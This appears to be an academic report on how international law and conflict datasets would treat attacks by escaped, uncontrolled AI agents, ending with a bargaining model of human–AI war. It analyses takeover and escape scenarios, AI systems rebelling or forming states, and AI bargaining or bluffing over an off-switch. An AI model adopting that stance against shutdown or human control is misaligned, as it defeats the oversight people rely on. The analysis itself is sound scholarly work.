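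The ICJ has given some weight to intention. In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it counted against the United States the lack of proof that certain mines and a missile had been aimed specifically at American ships. Many lawyers have criticised this passage. If a court followed it, an AI agent that attacked American water systems only because they were easy to reach might not have carried out an armed attack on the United States.

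Only one of the two parts of Johnston's argument still applies when no human decided anything. The gravity of an attack depends on the damage, which is the same whoever or whatever chose the target. The other part assumes that somebody is using the AI as a means. When a dam bursts and kills people across a border, lawyers do not call the flood an armed attack, because nobody attacked. An escaped AI is harder to classify because it selects targets and works around defences as an army does, but belongs to no state or organisation to which the attack could be attributed.

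Some lawyers treat "armed attack" as a plain description of events, and they could apply it even to an attack by an autonomous AI system. Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack. The right of self-defence also developed from an older right of self-preservation, which covered dangers from any source. India has argued at the UN that the right applies whether or not the attacker is a state. This reading fits the text well, although its supporters had human groups in mind. Even if it is correct, it establishes only that the victim may defend itself, not whose territory the victim may enter to do so.

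### When a state launched the AI but did not intend the attack

If investigators find that a state launched the AI, the victim will want to know whether that state broke the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Most writers say a state breaks the ban only if it acted intentionally, and usually only if it had a hostile intention towards the state that suffered the harm. On their view, a government whose drone kills people in the wrong country by mistake has not broken the ban. Buchan disagrees and would hold the government responsible whether or not it was at fault.

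The writers who require hostile intent cite the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which they see as the forerunner of Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. In the pact, states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", and a state can't pursue a policy by accident. These writers also regard force as a kind of coercion, which is hard to imagine without intent. Buchan answers that the Charter's ban is wider than the pact's and has become a rule against violence, whether or not the violence is meant to coerce anyone.

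Both sides cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as evidence. China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force, and some infer from this that an honest mistake is not a breach. Buchan replies that in the Security Council China called the attack a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. He admits that none of them named the ban. These speeches were also made in anger within hours of the bombing, so they are weak evidence of any state's considered legal opinion.

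Buchan's evidence from recent statements on cyber operations is better. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union also refers to expected effects. Buchan finds no government that makes intention or negligence a condition. A government can leave out a condition without rejecting it, but a requirement of hostile intent is hard to reconcile with "or reasonably expected".

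#### What the state must have caused

Buchan limits responsibility without fault by causation, because it would be harsh to make a state answer for everything that followed from its acts. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, which is easy to show if the state launched the AI. The link must also be close enough to justify holding the state responsible. Norway looks for a direct link, and the United States asks whether the force was a "proximate" result. Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state would have expected force to result.

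In one of his examples, a surveillance drone crashes in another country and hurts people. The state that sent it is responsible if it flew the drone into a forecast storm that the drone might not survive, but not if freak weather brought it down. Foreseeability differs from negligence here because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible for harm it should have expected.

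In an example closer to an AI adversary, a state plants an AI program in the isolated network of a foreign nuclear facility, and a technician accidentally lets it out onto the internet, where it does damage in other countries. Buchan would hold the state responsible even if it had tried to contain the program, because it could have foreseen that a hidden virus might escape.

Buchan also imagines software that a state sends to copy data secretly but that decides on its own to delete data or shut down networks. When he wrote, he understood that technology was not yet that advanced, but the incidents of July 2026 have brought it much closer. He argues that states should not deploy an AI unless they are reasonably confident of how it will behave. A state that deploys one without that confidence should answer for any force that results. Few governments could now claim such confidence about a capable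 agent. But if almost any misbehaviour is foreseeable, his test becomes hard to distinguish from the strict liability he wanted to avoid.

Even if Buchan is right, the victim of a breach of Article 2(4) may use force only if the breach is grave enough to be an armed attack and force is necessary to stop it. If the launching state has lost control of its agents and is trying to shut them down, bombing its defence ministry would not end the attacks and would therefore be punishment, which the law of self-defence does not allow.

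### Self-defence against attackers that are not states

If no state is responsible, the victim has to rely on a disputed right to defend itself against non-state actors. On the traditional view, self-defence is a right against other states. The ICJ described Article 51 as dealing with an armed attack by one state against another in its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank. A state can commit such an attack by sending an armed group or, under a 1974 UN definition of aggression, by being substantially involved. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that supplying a group with weapons or logistics was not enough. Two judges, Stephen Schwebel and Robert Jennings, thought this threshold was too high.

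The traditional view protects countries from having wars fought on their territory over something they did not do, but it can leave the victim of a very serious attack with no lawful military reply abroad. The day after al-Qaida attacked the United States in 2001, the Security Council referred to the right of self-defence, before anyone had established the Afghan government's role. Many governments have since claimed a right to fight armed groups in other countries. State practice has moved towards this broader right, although the ICJ has not endorsed it.

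The argument for this right, that victims need protection, applies just as well when the attacker is an AI system. But the governments that claimed the right were fighting organisations with members and bases, and none has claimed it against a program that nobody controls.

#### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Anyone who accepts the broader right still has to explain why the victim may use force in a country that did not attack it. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine allows the victim to act without that country's consent if its government will not or cannot stop the attackers.

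Terranova, following the American lawyer Ashley Deeks, traces the doctrine to the law of neutrality, under which a state at war could act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state failed to remove them. An early case involving a non-state group came in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Britain argued that the Americans had done nothing to stop the rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied in words lawyers still quote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

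The doctrine's most recent large test was the campaign against Islamic State in Syria, which began in 2014. The United States told the UN that the Syrian government could not and would not confront the group. Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia and others used similar language. Belgium relied more narrowly on the fact that Syria had lost effective control of the area the group held. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected that the strikes violated Syrian sovereignty. Russia had used the doctrine in 2002 to justify action against Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it insisted on the host state's consent or a Security Council mandate. This reversal suggests that governments' legal views depend partly on whose territory is involved.

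Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" test say that a sovereign state has a duty to control its territory, and that a state which fails in this duty cannot expect its neighbours to keep tolerating attacks. Critics reply that the victim state judges for itself whether the host is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks, with no outside check. They also doubt that neutrality law, which was made for wars between states, can justify force in a country that is at peace.

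Terranova proposes dropping "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" doctrine and keeping "unwilling". She expects non-state groups to use AI in attacks that poor countries lack the means to stop, so the "unable" test would expose the least developed countries to foreign strikes through no fault of their own.

Her article concerns people who use AI, but the objection is even stronger when nobody controls the AI, because rich countries might also be unable to stop it. If agents in a data centre in Virginia were attacking Mexico's power grid and the American authorities could not shut them down, the doctrine would let Mexico bomb Virginia. The United States, which has used the doctrine more than any other country, would surely reject that conclusion.

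Dropping "unable" from the "unwilling or unable" test would also restrict the victim state less than it seems. If a government that lacks the means to act accepts foreign help, it has consented. If it refuses help without a workable alternative, it begins to look unwilling. The word matters mainly when the victim has no time to ask or the other state has no functioning government to answer.

### Copies in several uninvolved countries

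Suppose investigators find copies of a hostile agent in commercial data centres in Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and Ireland, and none of the four governments launched it or knew about it. The easiest legal way to act against the copies in each country is with the government's consent. A government can allow foreign engineers or even soldiers to act on its territory, but only in ways its own authorities lawfully could. The consent has to come from the government, so an agreement with the building's owner would not be enough.

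Without the host state's consent, the victim would first have to show that force was necessary, meaning that nothing milder was reasonably likely to work. This is difficult when the enemy is running on rented machines, because a technician with an order from the local authorities can disconnect a server more precisely, and often sooner, than a missile can destroy it. Force becomes easier to justify if the host state refuses to act or has lost control of the site, for instance because the agents are using robots to defend a factory. Force must also help stop the attack, so destroying the data centre in Kenya would be hard to defend as necessary if identical copies of the agents in the other three countries could continue it.

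Most lawyers assess proportionality by comparing the force used with the force needed to end the attack, so a reply may do more damage than the attack. Harm to civilians and to other countries still counts against the reply. Uganda claimed to be defending itself against rebels who raided it from Congo, but the ICJ found in 2005 that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border was disproportionate.

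A state replying lawfully could therefore target the machines running the agents, the connections they use to direct attacks, and any robots or factories they have seized. It could not target the host's army or government buildings, and it normally could not destroy the host's power grid, even if a blackout were the quickest way to switch the agents off. The electromagnetic pulse weapons that some of RAND's players suggested would almost certainly be unlawful abroad, because they would disable hospitals and homes along with the servers.

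A remote operation that deleted the agents and damaged nothing else might not be a use of force, but it could still violate the host state's sovereignty. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, warns that the threshold for such a violation is unclear.

### Striking the wrong government

All of this assumes that the victim knows what attacked it. If the United States had struck China in the first week of RAND's scenario, it would have attacked a country that had done nothing. China would then have had a strong claim to self-defense, and each government could have believed that it was the victim.

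The law is unsettled on whether a state may be excused for striking the wrong country by mistake. A strict reading of Article 51 gives a right of self-defence only if an armed attack has actually occurred, so a state that makes this mistake breaks the law however careful it was. Buchan's view of Article 2(4) supports the same conclusion.

Other lawyers would excuse a reasonable mistake. Their main example is from 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. Iran called the attack deliberate, but added that even a mistake would have been grossly negligent and unlawful. The United States later compensated the victims'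 families without admitting responsibility.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts an excuse for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes, but only in on-the-spot reactions when there is no time to think. A warship captain with minutes to decide might qualify, but a president who orders a strike after a week of meetings would not.

A state might also leave the decision to a machine. For example, its autonomous underwater vehicles might sink two foreign warships that were passing peacefully along its coast, after mistaking them for attackers. Lawyers have tentatively proposed that the state should be responsible unless it acted in good faith and took the care a reasonable state would take. It would have to show that it had trained the system on enough good data, tested it in realistic conditions and reviewed its legality.

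A stricter proposal would require more checks, either as part of reasonable care or under a separate standard of "abundance of caution". Before deployment, the country would have to try to hack its own system, test it against rival AI systems, and be very confident in its performance. Vehicles that had passed such tests should not have fired on the two warships, so the country would probably be responsible. The higher standard seems right, because a country has time to deliberate before deploying such a system and an error may start a war.

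The same reasoning applies to software that automatically hacks back at the apparent source of an attack. Haataja notes that such software would have to make complex legal and factual judgements to be used lawfully abroad, and that errors could escalate a conflict. Such errors would be likely if an AI adversary attacked from other victims' computers.

No treaty specifies how sure a government must be before it strikes, but the International Court of Justice's ruling in the Oil Platforms case gives some idea. In 1988 a mine badly damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and the United States destroyed Iranian platforms in reply. The court called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and found that self-defence did not justify the attack. An intelligence assessment that put the chance of Chinese responsibility at 60 per cent would fall well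 short of conclusive evidence.

A wrongly accused government can reduce the risk of being attacked by contacting the victim at once and offering access to its records. If the victim finds its explanation credible, the victim can no longer claim that force against that government is necessary. The accused government may hesitate to open its military networks to a rival considering an attack, so the offer would probably work best through a neutral country or an agreed group of experts.

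### Means short of force

The least risky reply is to ask the host governments to disconnect the infected machines, giving them the addresses and offering to help. The request has legal weight because those governments have a duty of due diligence. If they do nothing, the victim state can impose sanctions or take other peaceful countermeasures against them.

The plea of necessity may justify a limited operation on a host state's territory when that state cannot be reached in time. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states affected. The plea does not depend on fault, so the victim need not identify an attacker. The Commission cites a British operation in 1967 as an example.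 When the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil, Britain bombed the wreck in international waters to burn the oil, and no government protested.

Deleting hostile agents from a foreign server is similar in some ways to destroying the tanker, since both involve destroying a dangerous thing that nobody is directing. But the tanker was not on another country's territory. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, Britain swept the channel for more mines to collect evidence, without Albania's permission, and the ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. A government that relied on necessity to enter foreign computers would therefore need a much more urgent reason than collecting evidence.

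A state also cannot use the plea if it contributed to the danger, which could exclude the United States if its own agencies had released the agents. Most lawyers think the plea cannot excuse a use of force, so it might cover deleting the agents but not bombing the building.

The Security Council has wider powers than any single state. It can act against any "threat to the peace", even one with no attacker, and in 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could order every UN member to disconnect machines running the agents, and authorise force against any that stayed connected. A state that has acted in self-defence must report this to the Council immediately, and its right to continue lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Any of the five permanent members could veto such measures, including one whose laboratory or company had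 built the agents.

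## Counting the conflict: interstate war, civil war and world war

Government lawyers would have to advise on self-defence within hours of an attack, but conflict researchers usually decide how to record an event months later. They disregard whether the force was lawful and what a government calls it. One of the two main projects considers what the parties said they were fighting over, as well as who fought and how many people died.

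### How the two projects sort wars

The Correlates of War project lists wars from 1816 onwards. Its founders, J. David Singer and Melvin Small, considered the taking of human life "the primary and dominant characteristic of war". Sarkees defines war in *The COW Typology of War* as sustained combat between organised armed forces in which at least 1,000 combatants die within twelve months. The count includes soldiers who die later of their wounds, or of disease in the war zone, but excludes all civilians. Small and Singer originally included civilians who died in civil wars, but the project dropped them in 1997 so it could compare wars of every type. The combat must also be mutual, so a massacre of prisoners does not count as a war, however many people die.

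A war's type depends on which parties do most of the fighting and whether they are states. For the period since 1920, Correlates of War's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) counts a country as a state if it belongs to the League of Nations or the UN, or if it has more than 500,000 people and hosts diplomatic missions from two major powers. Coders judge who does most of the fighting by which party causes the most deaths. Sarkees explains that counting a party's losses instead would understate the role of a state that fights with bombs and missiles and loses few people.

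A war's type can change while the fighting goes on. The project records civil wars in Afghanistan from 1978, then an extra-state war after Soviet troops took over most of the fighting in 1980, and another civil war when they left in 1989. The American attack on the Taliban government in 2001 started an inter-state war. After that government fell, the fighting against the Afghan resistance became a new extra-state war.

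The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) sets a much lower threshold of 25 deaths in a calendar year. Its main category, state-based conflict, covers fighting in which at least one party is a government. The parties must also have stated opposing positions on who should govern a state, on its political system or on the status of a territory, which the *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) calls an incompatibility. Coders record what the parties say they are fighting over and do not guess at deeper reasons. UCDP classifies a conflict as a war if at least 1,000 people die in a year.

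*UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) includes civilian bystanders who die in crossfire or indiscriminate bombing, as long as the attackers were aiming at the other side's forces or representatives. It excludes indirect deaths, such as those from hunger.

| Project | Category | Who fights | Deaths required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | Inter-state war | States on both sides | 1,000 combatants in twelve months |
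| Correlates of War | Extra-state war | A state, outside its borders, against a non-state force | 1,000 combatants in twelve months |
| Correlates of War | Intra-state war | Parties inside one state, usually its government and rebels | 1,000 combatants in twelve months |
| Correlates of War | Non-state war | Non-state forces, outside state territory or across borders | 1,000 combatants in twelve months |
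| UCDP | State-based conflict | A government against another government or a named group | 25 in a calendar year |
| UCDP | Non-state conflict | Two organised groups, neither of them a government | 25 in a calendar year |
| UCDP | One-sided violence | A government or a named group against civilians | 25 civilians in a calendar year |

### Coding the Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND's scenario begins with 26 deaths in Los Angeles, just above UCDP's threshold. A single attack can pass the threshold, as the 1998 Omagh bombing did when it killed 29 people in Northern Ireland. But if two of the 26 turned out to have died in an ordinary traffic accident, the Los Angeles attack would fall below it. UCDP also counts deaths by calendar year, and RAND set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026. Deaths on both sides of New Year could leave both years below the threshold.

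The hijacked vehicles would count as arms under UCDP's definition, which covers any material means, including sticks, stones and water. UCDP also counts the airliners used on 11 September 2001 as arms.

UCDP may leave out an event if it is unclear who was involved or how organised they were, as in the first week of the scenario, but it also publishes monthly provisional data under looser rules. The *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh 2026) describes a placeholder for unidentified actors, "XXX" followed by a number for the country, and flags such as "Check Dyad" for events where it is unclear which two parties were fighting. The Los Angeles attack might stay in the provisional data until investigators named somebody.

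If the attack were attributed to China, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) would have a party it recognises, but it would still need a stated dispute between China and the United States over government or territory. Without one, coders might record the deaths as one-sided violence by the Chinese government. Correlates of War would not list a war unless 1,000 combatants died in the fighting that followed. Players in RAND's game said a Chinese attack would be an act of war, so the United States might go to war over an event that neither project counts as a war.

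#### Agents that nobody controls

Once the players learn that nobody controls the agents, the attack no longer fits UCDP's definition of a state-based conflict. An opposition organisation must be a "non-governmental group of people" that has announced a name and uses armed force to influence the outcome of the stated dispute. The agents are not people, and because they do not communicate, they have announced no name and stated no aim. UCDP's coders need a statement before they can treat the seizure of factories as a claim to territory. They sometimes accept one made after the violence, if a leader of the group takes responsibility for the earlier deaths.

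An AI agent could easily supply a name and an aim. It could publish a manifesto under an invented name, demand the president's resignation and claim responsibility for the Los Angeles attack. Lawyers look for much more than this in an organised armed group, namely command and discipline, but for the coders the main remaining obstacle to counting the agents as a party would be the words "of people". The coders probably were not thinking of machines when they wrote those words. But Pettersson also says the data concern "consciously conducted and planned political campaigns", and a manifesto that any language model could write is weak evidence of such a campaign.

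The deaths must also come from fighting between the parties. RAND does not say who the 26 victims were. If the agents drove hijacked cars into commuters, the deaths would not be battle-related, because the agents were not attacking the government's forces or representatives. If the same commuters had instead died in the crossfire of an attack by the agents on an army convoy, all 26 deaths would count.

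An attack on commuters comes closer to one-sided violence, which requires no stated aim. But the *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) requires the killer to be a government or a named group, and its definition of a group again refers to people. UCDP's general definitions also require the violence to be deliberate, and RAND's players did not know whether the attack was an accident.

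The agents might fit best under non-state conflict. The *UCDP Non-state Conflict Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) covers unnamed informal groups if a clear pattern of connected incidents shows both sides using armed force. The category is broad enough to include fighting between supporters of two Egyptian football clubs in 2012. Some of RAND's players thought groups of civilians might have to fight the agents' robots. If they did, and 25 people died within a year, the main obstacle to counting the fighting as a non-state conflict would be the definition's unstated assumption that a group consists of people. The army's battles with the same robots would still not count as a state-based conflict.

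Correlates of War would exclude the scenario for a different reason. Its general definition of war requires a minimum number of combatant deaths, and RAND's scenario mentions none. The definition does not require a name or a stated aim, and agents that directed robots in coordinated attacks might count as organised armed forces.

Suppose the agents then killed 1,000 American soldiers in a year of sustained fighting. If most of the fighting was in the United States, a coder could make a reasonable case for an intra-state war, since Correlates of War's *Codebook for Intra-State Wars* (2023) covers wars that take place mainly within a state's recognised territory. If American troops mainly fought the agents in foreign factories, Correlates of War's *Extra-State Wars Codebook* (2023) would be the better match, since it covers a state fighting a non-state force outside its borders.

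### Whether destroyed machines count as losses

Neither project would count a destroyed robot or a deleted copy of an agent as a death. Correlates of War counts armed personnel, UCDP counts people, and both treat machines as equipment. Uppsala University's *Record number of conflicts between states* reports at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, and that figure includes none of the enormous number of drones the two countries have lost.

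When one side consists entirely of machines, a death count measures only the other side's losses. This makes it harder to apply one of Small and Singer's older rules for civil wars, which required both sides to resist effectively. An unprepared weaker side could meet this requirement by inflicting at least five per cent as many deaths as it suffered. People fighting an AI could not, because the AI's side has nobody to kill. They would have to meet the alternative test, that both sides had organised for violence from the start.

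Counting copies of the agents would create worse problems. Thousands of copies may be running at once, and deleting them achieves little if another machine can restore them. If each copy counted as a death, switching off one server running 1,000 copies would be enough to meet the Correlates of War threshold. Robots are easier to count, but the loss of a delivery robot indicates very little about a war's severity.

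Deaths are also a poor measure of a war in which few humans fight on either side. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine governments replacing soldiers with many millions of drones, partly to reduce casualties. Two states with such armies could wreck each other's industries with fewer than 1,000 soldiers killed. They might not qualify as participants, because Correlates of War requires a state to lose 100 people or send at least 1,000 armed personnel into combat.

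An AI adversary could also kill large numbers of civilians in ways that neither project records as battle deaths. After a winter storm cut off electricity to millions of Texans in February 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. If AI agents deliberately caused a similar blackout, UCDP would probably treat most of the deaths as indirect.

Such gaps would mislead anyone who uses these data to judge whether the world is becoming more violent. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses UCDP's data to count 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946. An AI attack that killed 100,000 civilians might not raise that count.

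Researchers could add a category for violence by machines that nobody controls, and record all the deaths it causes along with other harm, such as days without power or water. This seems better than broadening the definition of a party to a conflict, because existing figures would remain comparable over time. Correlates of War set a precedent by adding non-state wars when it revised its typology. Thresholds also vary between projects. The political scientist Jason Lyall, for example, used 500 battle deaths in his dataset of conventional wars.

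### World war

In law, both world wars were armed conflicts between states. Correlates of War codes them as inter-state wars, because a war between states does not change its type when more states join. The dataset has a separate record for each participant, except that Italy has two for the Second World War, one as a loser until 1943 and one as a winner afterwards. UCDP's list of conflicts begins in 1946, so it includes neither war.

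Historians have no agreed definition of a world war, but they generally use the term for a war in which great powers fight each other in several regions and on a huge scale. Winston Churchill applied it to the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763, in which Britain and France fought in Europe, North America and India. American and Chinese troops fought each other in the Korean War, which killed perhaps two to three million people, but the war stayed in one region and few people call it a world war. The war that began in Congo in 1998 drew in armies from much of Africa. Some writers call it "Africa's world war", and the qualifier fits because no great power sent an army.

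The worldwide AI attack in RAND's scenario might eventually be large enough to count as a world war, but if the United States, China and Russia all fought the agents, the great powers would not be fighting each other. The campaign against Islamic State is a partial precedent, because the United States and Russia both fought the group. King Abdullah of Jordan called that struggle a third world war, but he was trying to rally other countries, and historians have not adopted the term.

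UCDP would split a global war against AI agents into many conflicts. It sorts state-based conflicts by the country whose government or territory is in dispute, even if the same group is fighting everywhere. For example, it codes separate conflicts over Kurdistan for the different countries that control parts of it. If coders accepted the agents as a party, an attack on 40 countries could become 40 conflicts, each needing at least 25 deaths to be counted. A country that lost 20 people would not appear in the data, even if thousands had died worldwide.

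World wars may have had great powers on both sides only because nobody else could fight on that scale, and in everyday speech people might well call a worldwide war against machines a world war. Planners have more reason to avoid the term, because it suggests mobilising against rival states, while RAND's players thought they would need China's help against the agents.

The label "world war" would fit if the crisis led governments to fight each other. If the United States wrongly blamed China, attacked it and drew in both countries' allies, the result could be a world war between states, regardless of what the agents did. Correlates of War can count a state in two wars at once if its opponents are different, so coders could in principle list the fighting against the agents separately.

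### Civil war

In ordinary usage, a civil war is a war among the people of one country over who should govern it or whether part of it may leave. Lawyers normally classify it as a non-international armed conflict. Correlates of War treats civil wars as intra-state wars in which the national government is one of the parties, and divides them into wars for central control and wars over local issues. UCDP calls such a conflict intrastate, or internationalised intrastate if another government sends troops.

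The Robot Insurgency scenario is not a civil war in the ordinary sense. The agents belong to no country and have expressed no view on who should govern any country. It makes little difference that some run on American computers or that an American company may have built them. Even if Correlates of War classified the fighting as an intra-state war because of its location, coders could not tell whether the agents, whose motives are unknown, were fighting for central control or over local issues.

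UCDP's coding rules would produce a strange result if an AI captured a capital city. UCDP defines a government as the party that controls the capital, whether or not it is the rightful ruler. Under a literal reading, AI agents that controlled Washington would be the government of the United States, and the elected president would be leading the opposition. Coders would surely refuse to apply the definition this way, but they would need to explain why.

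#### Robotics companies against their own governments

"Civil war" is a better label when people are directing the machines. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies in 2029 have fleets of robots that can mine, manufacture and build more robots. Many employees become more loyal to their company than to their country. When foreign spy drones approach one company's facilities, the company destroys them and then attacks drone bases in the foreign country without its own government's permission.

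In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, a government sends law enforcement to take control of a company. The company's executives, fearing for their lives and freedom, launch a covert cyberattack on the government, which traces the attack and responds with military force. Robotics companies elsewhere are terrified by the precedent, and many begin fighting their own governments. Critch and Tsimerman call the result both "multiple civil wars in parallel" and a "global civil war". They present the scenario as possible and preventable, but do not estimate its likelihood.

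"Multiple civil wars in parallel" is the more accurate of the two descriptions. When several armed organisations cooperate, UCDP asks which one "calls the shots". In this story the companies sympathise with each other, but each makes its own decisions, so coders would look for a separate conflict in each country.

The companies have names and consist of people, so they pass two tests that RAND's agents fail. It is less clear that their dispute qualifies. A company that only wants the police to leave is not contesting who governs the country, but one that demands self-rule for its sites has a dispute over territory. Correlates of War would also require 1,000 combatant deaths in each country, a threshold that might take a long time to reach if robots did most of the fighting.

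The story ends when one company releases a lethal pathogen, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. UCDP counts biological weapons as arms, so it would classify the attack as one-sided violence, not war, if the company meant to kill civilians.

The robots in this story are weapons, not AI adversaries, as long as executives direct them. They would become adversaries if the executives lost control and the robots kept fighting. Under Correlates of War's rules, a war ends and another may begin when a different party takes over most of the fighting. The civil war would then be over, and coders would have to decide whether robots without human leaders can count as armed forces.

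## Treating humans and AI systems as two sides that could bargain

Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to study whether the parties to a war could have avoided it, a question that lawyers and conflict researchers don't need to ask when they classify a war. In this model, war happens when two sides cannot agree on, or trust, a deal that both would prefer to fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) and argues that humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to fail to reach such a deal.

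### Who the two sides are

Goldstein defines war broadly, as any large, sustained violent conflict fought to achieve some goal. The definition does not require a state, a minimum number of deaths or humans on both sides. A malfunction that killed thousands of people would not count as a war, because it would have no goal.

He limits his argument to AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, that can predict what others will do and plan around it, and that have roughly human levels of power. He expects goals to conflict partly because developers train AI systems instead of writing goals into them, so a system may learn goals its developers did not intend. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more power and resources, which humans want too. He thinks weaker systems would pose little danger, and that the model would not help explain conflict with vastly stronger ones, just as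 it does not help explain people stepping on anthills.

One objection is that AI systems have no government, so they could not coordinate well enough to fight a war. Goldstein replies that they might form a government. They could start with labor strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that helps them all, vote online and set up police forces to protect themselves. Police strong enough to resist a small country could also collect taxes. Such an AI state could fight interstate wars.

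Goldstein also thinks AI systems without a government of their own could fight civil wars. In the version he considers perhaps most likely, states force AI systems to work and give them few rights, so the systems have a reason to rebel. Humans and AIs would then resemble two ethnic groups in one country, and even poorly coordinated AIs might manage a guerrilla war. He is especially worried about countries with weak institutions, which are more prone to civil war. If AI systems won a civil war there, they would have a state and could then fight wars against other states.

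Existing categories fit both routes badly. Lawyers normally expect a state to have a permanent population, a territory, a government and the ability to deal with other states. AI systems that captured a weak country might meet these conditions if its people stayed, but a government that existed only online would have no territory and arguably no population. The second route counts as a civil war only if AI systems can be a party to it, which current law and the main datasets do not allow.

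### The range of possible deals

Goldstein takes his model from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the observation that war destroys things both sides value. Both would do better if they agreed on the likely result in advance and skipped the fighting. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why a government expected to gain from it and why it could not get as much by negotiating.

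Suppose humans and an AI dispute a prize worth 100, such as control of a large share of the world's computing power. The winner of a war would take all of it, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and humans have a 60 per cent chance of winning. On average, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the humans and 40 − 10 = 30 to the AI. Humans should therefore accept any split that gives them at least 50, and the AI should accept any split that gives humans no more than 70, since that leaves it at least 30. Any split that gives humans between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war.

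If humans would win a war with probability p, and fighting would lose the two sides c<sub>H</sub> and c<sub>A</sub> as shares of the prize, both sides prefer a deal to war when the human share is between p − c<sub>H</sub> and p + c<sub>A</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two losses. Greater strength gets a side a better deal without making war more likely, because it shifts the range without narrowing it. For example, if humans had an 80 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose 10 per cent of the prize by fighting, the range would run from 70 to 90 per cent.

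The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize. Humans and an AI could strike a deal even over an off-switch, which seems indivisible because humans either can turn the AI off or can't. The two sides could agree that humans will use the switch only in certain circumstances, or even draw lots for it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such deals exist even when the prize is indivisible, and that the real difficulty is getting the loser to respect them.

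### Why the two sides might miss a deal

#### They disagree about who would win

Suppose humans still put their chance of winning at 60 per cent, but the AI puts its chance at 70 per cent. The AI now expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and will not accept less. Humans still demand at least 50. The two demands add up to 110, so no split of 100 can satisfy both.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning would be hard to estimate. A score on an AI test cannot be converted into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought a war between humans and AI systems, and some familiar weapons, such as poison gas, do not affect software. Developers understand little of how their models reach decisions, and the models sometimes behave unexpectedly in new situations.

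However, both sides might be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds that humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, that humans may be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile servant, and that both sides have reason to bluff.

Only bluffing fits the original theory well. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one must know something it cannot credibly share. For example, an AI could prove it could shut down a power grid by revealing the software flaw it planned to use, but engineers would then fix the flaw. If it only claimed to know of such a flaw, humans would suspect a bluff. Overconfidence and different ways of reasoning may well cause wars too, but they are hard to reconcile with Goldstein's assumption that both sides mostly act rationally.

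What the sides don't know about each other also matters. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of formal models, reports that a mediator can keep the peace between two sides that know each other's strength but not how much the other dislikes fighting, provided that neither gains by striking first. The mediator proposes a split in proportion to strength, and both accept. If strength is secret, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, because a weak side would always claim to be strong. By this reasoning, measuring what an AI can do is more useful than the psychological profile that RAND's players wanted, though a profile might help establish whether the AI has goals at all.

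Fighting should gradually settle a disagreement about each side's strength. Powell cites evidence that the two sides in a long civil war usually understand each other's abilities after a few years, so ignorance of those abilities poorly explains why such wars continue. If an AI kept improving, its human opponents might take longer to understand what it could do.

#### One side is getting stronger

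War can also break out between sides that agree about the odds. Suppose humans have a 60 per cent chance of winning today, but everybody knows that the AI's chance will soon rise to 90 per cent. A war would then be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to the AI, so humans could expect at most 20 from any deal made then, whereas fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to them. The AI might promise to stick to today's split, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

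Humans might therefore start a preventive war. Fearon stresses that the declining side can have this motive because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a later attack.

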